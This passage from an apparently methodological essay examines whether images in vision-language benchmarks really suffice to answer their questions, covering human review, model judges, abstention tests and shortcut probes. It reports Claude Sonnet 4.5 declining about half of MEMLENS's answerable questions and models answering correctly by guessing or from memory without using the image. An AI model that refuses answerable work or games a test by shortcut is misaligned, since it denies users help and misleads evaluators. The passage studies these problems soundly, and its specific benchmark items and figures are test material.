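When people answer an item incorrectly, showing them the answer key afterwards helps to explain why. If they can then point to the evidence in the image, the item was hard or they missed something. If they can't, even with zoom and plenty of time, the image is probably not enough. This order avoids the bias of seeing the key first.

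Filtering the questions also raises the human score. People were right 80.3% of the time on Kelly and colleagues' 315 original questions and 90.8% of the time on the 136 that remained after filtering. The filter removed every question that more than one of the four people got wrong, so the higher figure partly reflects the filter itself. Testing new participants on the filtered questions would give a fairer estimate.

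Even a fair, high score shows only that people can reach the keyed answer from the image and what they already know. A doctor may think of Perthes disease from the patient's age alone, and anyone can estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing it. Excluding specialist knowledge, as *HumanSightBench* does, removes the first kind of help but not the second. Researchers already test models without the image, and the same control for people is to give a similar group only the question. If that group scores nearly as well, the original human score is little evidence that the image is enough.

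## Automatic checks that the image is enough

A few people can check several hundred items by hand, but a generator can produce tens of thousands of candidates. Designers therefore often use a model judge, a VLM or language model instructed to decide whether an image supports an answer. A model judge is fast and gets the same instructions for every item, but its decision can be wrong if it misreads the image or can produce the answer without it.

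### One item, two judges

*MEMLENS* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 789 questions about long conversations in which a user shares pictures with an assistant. Two judges filter the candidate questions. To test visual necessity, a text judge receives the conversation without its images, and the filter removes the question if the judge can find the answer there. To test visual sufficiency, an image judge receives the image and the question, and the filter keeps the question only if these are enough to determine the answer.

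One published question is about the shape of Mount Fuji in an artwork that the user's friend in Tokyo was studying. The conversation doesn't name the artwork, but the attached image is Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, which has a small Mount Fuji in the background. The keyed answer is "Triangular". The item passes because the text judge finds no shape in the conversation and the image judge finds a triangular mountain in the print.

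Both verdicts are reasonable, but the item is weak, because most people would guess "triangular" without seeing the print. Such items get through because the text judge is told to mark a question as unanswerable from the text unless the text explicitly contains the answer, even if the judge could make an educated guess. The filter therefore misses text that only narrows down the answer. Ren and colleagues also describe a check in which GPT-5.1 gets only the question and removes items that can be answered from general knowledge. The Mount Fuji item evidently passed that check too.

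Each judge can make two kinds of error on this item:

| Judge | Why it might wrongly keep the item | Why it might wrongly reject the item |
|---|---|---|
| Text judge | It treats "triangular" as a mere guess. | Its prompt includes the keyed answer, so it may read a passing mention of a peak as a leak. |
| Image judge | It knows the shape of Mount Fuji, or this famous print, and doesn't need the image. | It overlooks the small mountain behind the wave. |

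Ren and colleagues describe the image judge as having the same structure as the text judge. If the image judge's prompt also includes the keyed answer, the judge has the same bias as a human reviewer who sees the key.

The human review that followed suggests the text judge missed a lot. Reviewers checked about 20,000 candidates. Of those they removed, 31% had an image that lacked the information needed to answer, and 23% leaked the answer in the question. Ren and colleagues are inconsistent about whether all 20,000 had already passed the automatic filters. If all of them had, more than half of the removals were for faults the text judge should have caught.

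Ren and colleagues also tested 634 finished questions with and without their images, supplying the relevant facts from the conversation each time. GPT-5.4 scored 93.1% with the images and 1.7% without them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89.4% and 1.9%. The scores with images are good evidence that the images and facts together are enough to answer the questions, because the models reached the keyed answers without being shown those answers.

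The scores without images are weaker evidence that the text has no clues, because they are lower than guessing would produce. In 91 of the 194 questions about time, the task is to say which of two durations is longer, so guessing would get about 45 of those 91 right. GPT-5.4 got only about 10 of all 194 right. The models probably declined to answer, because the benchmark's standard prompt instructs them to reply "Insufficient information" when the conversation doesn't settle a question. Asking for a best guess would show how much the text narrows down the possible answers.

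### How often model judges agree with people

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* studies VLMs that zoom in on parts of an image before answering. It compares a model judge's verdicts on whether the zoomed-in crops are enough with people's verdicts. The judge, GPT-4o, receives only the crops and their positions in the image, without the keyed answer, and may reply "I don't know". The crops count as enough if its answer matches the key. The study runs each judgement five times and takes the majority verdict.

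The images come from V\*, the benchmark from the previous section that tests perception of small details, and HR-Bench, which has images at 4K and 8K resolution. Agreement is given as a percentage and as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

| Images | Agreement | κ, all questions | κ, questions about one object | κ, questions about several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 90.8% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
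| HR-Bench 4K, sample | 88.2% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| HR-Bench 8K, sample | 87.2% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Agreement was slightly lower (κ of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.70) on whether the crops support the tested model's answer.

These figures are respectable, but another result in the study suggests that the judge often misses evidence that is in the image. In one experiment, a model learned to "zoom in" on nearly the whole picture, so GPT-4o saw almost the complete image. Its accuracy was still only 58.1% on V\*, and 58.6% and 53.6% on the two HR-Bench sets. Published human accuracy on V\* is about 99%, so nearly all of its images should contain the answer. Most of the "not enough" verdicts on these near-complete images must therefore come from GPT-4o's difficulty seeing small details. A designer who filtered V\* with this judge would discard many good items and keep those with larger, clearer objects.

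As the judge, GPT-4o overestimated how often the crops were sufficient for V\*'s questions about the spatial relation between two objects. For the study's own model, it judged them sufficient in 55.3% of these questions, while people did so in 38.2%. Lucky guesses are a likely reason, since such questions have few possible answers.

The results also depend on the judge and settings. The table gives the share of V\* questions for which the crops of three models were enough.

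| Who judged | DeepEyes | Pixel-Reasoner | The study's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 43.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o, main setting | 59.4% | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o, temperature 0.2 | 63.5% | 52.5% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4o, temperature 0.5 | 64.7% | 48.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o, reworded prompt | 59.4% | 51.4% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 45.9% | 70.2% |

Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output. All six rows rank the three models in the same order, so the judge is adequate for comparing them. It is less reliable for measuring what share of images are enough, since Pixel-Reasoner's figure ranges from 41.0% to 52.5% with the same crops. Gemini 3.1 Pro's totals are the closest to the human ones, but similar totals don't guarantee agreement on individual questions.

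### Partial support and correct answers with wrong facts

*EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) grades images on a three-level scale, which, unlike a yes-or-no check, can identify images that are relevant but don't settle the question. An agent explores a simulated scene, keeps some of the images and answers a question from them. GPT-5.5 then grades the kept images 1 if they contain decisive evidence that a viewer can verify, 0.5 if they are relevant but leave the question open, and 0 if the decisive evidence is missing. It receives the question, the options and the keyed answer, but not the agent's answer, so it can't give the images a higher grade just because the agent was right.

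Suppose the question is whether a ball is in the left or right cupboard. An image gets a support grade of 1 if it shows the ball in an open cupboard, 0.5 if it shows something round behind a door that is ajar, and 0 if both doors are closed. An agent answers four such questions and gets three right, on images graded 1, 0.5 and 0. Its accuracy is 75%, but its support-weighted accuracy is (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 37.5%.

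Li and colleagues warn against reading the other 37.5 points as answers from memory or luck, because the judge doesn't see the text messages that tell the agent how its actions turned out. An agent may have learned something from those messages that no image shows.

The weighting matters because an agent can do well on some of these tests without looking. On EXPRESS-Bench, which asks questions about simulated buildings, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 53.8 for answer correctness when it had only the question. It scored 40.1 when it explored with a camera in a simple set-up, and 63.1 with EviSeek's method. When scores were weighted by whether the observations supported the answer, they fell to 19.5 for the simple set-up and 41.6 for EviSeek's method.

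A model can misread an image and still answer correctly, even when the image contains decisive evidence. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 2,650 four-option questions about scientific figures. A typical question requires a model to identify a material in one panel and read its measurements in another. The model chooses an option and briefly explains its choice.

For 251 of the questions, GPT-6 Astra compared the explanations of 15 models with the figure and with human-reviewed notes. It checked the object, the experimental condition, the link between the panels, and the value read from the figure. In one case, Qwen3.5-4B chose the correct cell type but confused the treated samples with the controls and reported the wrong ratio.

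Among correct answers, the share with at least one explicit factual error ranged from 8.4% to 56.6%. Many of these correct answers could be guesses. If a model knows some answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, the share of its correct answers that are guesses is (1 − A) / (3A), where A is its accuracy. The last column gives this estimate for six of the models.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and all four facts | Correct answers with an explicit error | Correct answers expected from luck |
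|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 75.7% | 66.1% | 8.4% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.1% | 57.4% | 18.8% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71.3% | 62.6% | 10.6% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 37.5% | 24.8% | 30% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46.2% | 19.1% | 48.3% | 39% |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.0% | 14.3% | 56.6% | 41% |

Luck alone could explain most or all of the stronger models' errors. The weakest models have more errors than luck predicts, so some of their correct answers probably come from clues in the options or from partly correct readings. Lu and colleagues emphasise that requiring correct facts reverses the order of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek led by only two questions on accuracy, so the two were practically tied. GPT-5.4 mini's 13-question lead when the facts also count is more informative.

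In the crop study, a judge such as GPT-4o can match the answer key after misreading the crops, as the models in CrossPanel did. The study would still count that match as proof that the crops are enough. Asking the judge to state what it sees and checking the statement would catch some of these cases.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a hint could correct wrong readings. On 57 questions, they told Qwen3.5-35B which object and condition to look for, but not the requested measurement. The model then read the right value on 13 more questions, a gain of 22.8 percentage points. For at least those 13, the figure contained the value and the model had read the wrong part of it. A hint like this can therefore distinguish a model's failure from an insufficient image.

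### Pairs of strong and weak views

A check for sufficiency should also test whether models abstain when an image is not enough to answer the question. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* introduces DriveAnswer, which has 20,151 questions, each paired with two sets of camera views from the same nuScenes scene. The strong set contains everything needed to answer, while the weak set lacks some of it, so the right response is to abstain. The question and the facts of the scene are the same for both sets, and the weak images are not blurred or degraded.

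Suppose the question is whether a white van ahead is moving. Several frames taken over a second or two would show whether it moves relative to the road, but a single frame may not, even if the whole van is clearly visible. A clear view of the object may also be insufficient when the answer depends on a second camera or on recognising the same car in a later frame. A judge that only checks whether the object is visible would wrongly accept the insufficient images in all these cases.

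DriveAnswer uses a list of required evidence for each question, rather than a model's opinion, to decide which views are enough. The list contains items such as the vehicle, its position relative to a lane, or its identity across frames. A set of views is sufficient only if the dataset's annotations of objects, movements and maps show that it supports everything on the list. People review the unclear cases. This keeps a judge's general knowledge from affecting the labels, but the labels depend on the list being right. For example, a person might infer that a van is parked from a single frame showing its doors open, even though the list requires several frames.

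A model succeeds on a pair only if it answers the strong version correctly and abstains on the weak one, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero. In the main test of 2,830 questions, the best model without special training answered 67.3% of the strong versions correctly. Only 21.6% of the pairs met the full standard, which also requires the model to locate all the evidence in the images.

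Unpaired tests can make a model that often declines to answer seem good at noticing missing evidence. *MEMLENS* has 90 questions whose evidence Ren and colleagues removed, so the correct response is to decline. With the shortest conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 97.8% of them, but it also declined 353 of the 699 answerable questions, so its high score on the 90 mostly reflects a general tendency to decline.

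### Shortcuts in questions that have no answer

*From Knowing to Abstaining* used text-only and image-only probes to show that tests of abstention can also have shortcuts. The table gives the probes' accuracy in predicting whether a question is answerable, on each whole benchmark and on its most predictable part.

| Benchmark | Text only, overall | Text only, most predictable part | Image only, overall | Image only, most predictable part |
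|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 58.1% |
| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 99.8% | 54.4% | 74.7% |
| TUBench | 68.7% | 77.9% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| VAD-R | 48.2% | 50.0% | 47.6% | 48.8% |

The near-perfect image-only score comes from TUBench's questions about tables, which its designers made unanswerable by blanking out cells. A blank in the relevant cell is a good reason to abstain, but the probe doesn't receive the question, so it can't identify that cell. It succeeds because any blank cell predicts "unanswerable". Adding answerable questions about tables with an irrelevant blank cell would remove this cue.

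DriveAnswer could have a similar problem. If the weak sets tend to have fewer frames or cameras, a model could learn to abstain whenever it gets few images. The input also includes camera names and frame timing, so a probe could test for this using only that metadata and the question. If the probe predicted which sets are weak, some successful abstentions might not depend on what the images show. Some questions do need several frames, so having too few is sometimes a good reason to abstain, and the probe's score would have to be compared across question types.

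VAD-R, the paper's own benchmark, uses a two-stage filter. A text probe first reduced 30,386 generated questions to the 8,357 whose answerability was hardest to predict from the wording. Qwen3.6-27B then compared the 4,066 of these labelled unanswerable with their images, and 926 passed. The benchmark pairs them with 926 answerable questions.

The low pass rate may be partly a side effect of the text filter. If a question is plainly answerable but has the wrong label, a good text probe will disagree with the label, and the filter will keep the question because the probe failed to predict it. Like B-Clean, the filter from the section on blind tests, this filter can keep questions with wrong labels, so the second stage is essential. The text probe's near-chance scores on VAD-R are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the filter and the final probe both use representations from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.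 A probe based on a different model might find cues that both missed.

One VAD-R experiment also tests whether models can judge if the image is enough to answer the question.

| Models | Answerable questions judged answerable | Unanswerable questions judged unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, average | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Three closed models, average | 68.4% | 94.9% |

Suppose a designer uses such a judge on 1,000 candidate items, of which 100 have insufficient images. An average closed model would keep about 5 of the 100 bad items and 616 of the 900 good ones, lowering the share of bad items from 10% to 0.8%. An average open model would keep 22 bad items and 695 good ones, lowering the share to 3.1%. Either filter helps but discards roughly a quarter to a third of the good items. The estimate depends on imperfect labels. A manual audit of 100 test questions found that 93% were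 annotated correctly.

The same models rarely abstained when they had to answer the question. The open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions and the closed ones 16.3%. A judge that tries to answer may therefore guess where one that rates the image would have found it insufficient, even if the prompt allows the answering judge to say "I don't know". In the crop study, the judge that tried to answer was too lenient on the spatial questions, which fits this pattern.

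### When the judge already knows the answer

Most of the errors described so far should shrink as judges get better at detecting small details, but another problem could get worse as their general knowledge improves. For example, an item might ask for the height of a refrigerator in a photograph of a kitchen with nothing to set the scale. The keyed answer is 1.78 m. A judge answers 1.8 m based on the typical height of refrigerators, which is close enough to count as correct, so the image passes as sufficient. A tested model can then give the same answer the same way and be credited with measuring the refrigerator from the image.

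A judge told to use only the image may still rely on what it knows about the usual sizes of objects, such as refrigerators. In the falsified-number experiments, models leaned towards familiar sizes even after they were told in the system message to trust the supplied number. High agreement with people doesn't rule this out, because people also know these sizes.

A judge without the answer key can't search the image for support for a given answer, but it can still recall that answer. To test for this, the judge first tries to answer several times without the image, using the same prompt. If it usually succeeds, its success with the image doesn't show that the image is enough, and a person should decide. The text judge in *MEMLENS* does something similar, but it may reply that the answer can't be determined, and its prompt tells it not to count an educated guess. If it had been required to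 give its best guess, it would probably have answered "triangular".

Swapping the image tests the judge more directly. The crop study did this to the models under test by replacing each crop with one from the wrong place. On V\*, this lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 for Pixel-Reasoner, whereas inserting one mistake into their written reasoning lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points. The study interprets this as a sign that the models largely ignore the crops, but they still had the original image and may have found the answer there. A judge that receives only crops can't do that, so if it gives the keyed answer from a crop of the wrong area, it must be relying on knowledge or luck.

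Another option is to use several judges. Asking one model the same question several times, as the crop study did with its five votes, reduces random variation but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. A second model from another company helps more with errors of perception, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter than GPT-4o on V\*'s spatial questions. It helps less with shared knowledge, since every large model has been trained on text about refrigerators and Mount Fuji. The models in the MMStar audit often chose the same wrong option, so agreement among three judges may be little more evidence than one judge's verdict.

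Items with unusual answers offer a stricter test of the judge. If a kitchen image shows a refrigerator 1.2 m tall and a door frame of known height, the image is enough, and a judge that measures will answer about 1.2 m, while one that relies on memory will say 1.8 m. Designers could mix such items with others from which they have removed the scale, and accept a judge only if it handles both correctly. People would need to verify the measurements for some items, but far fewer than in a full human review.
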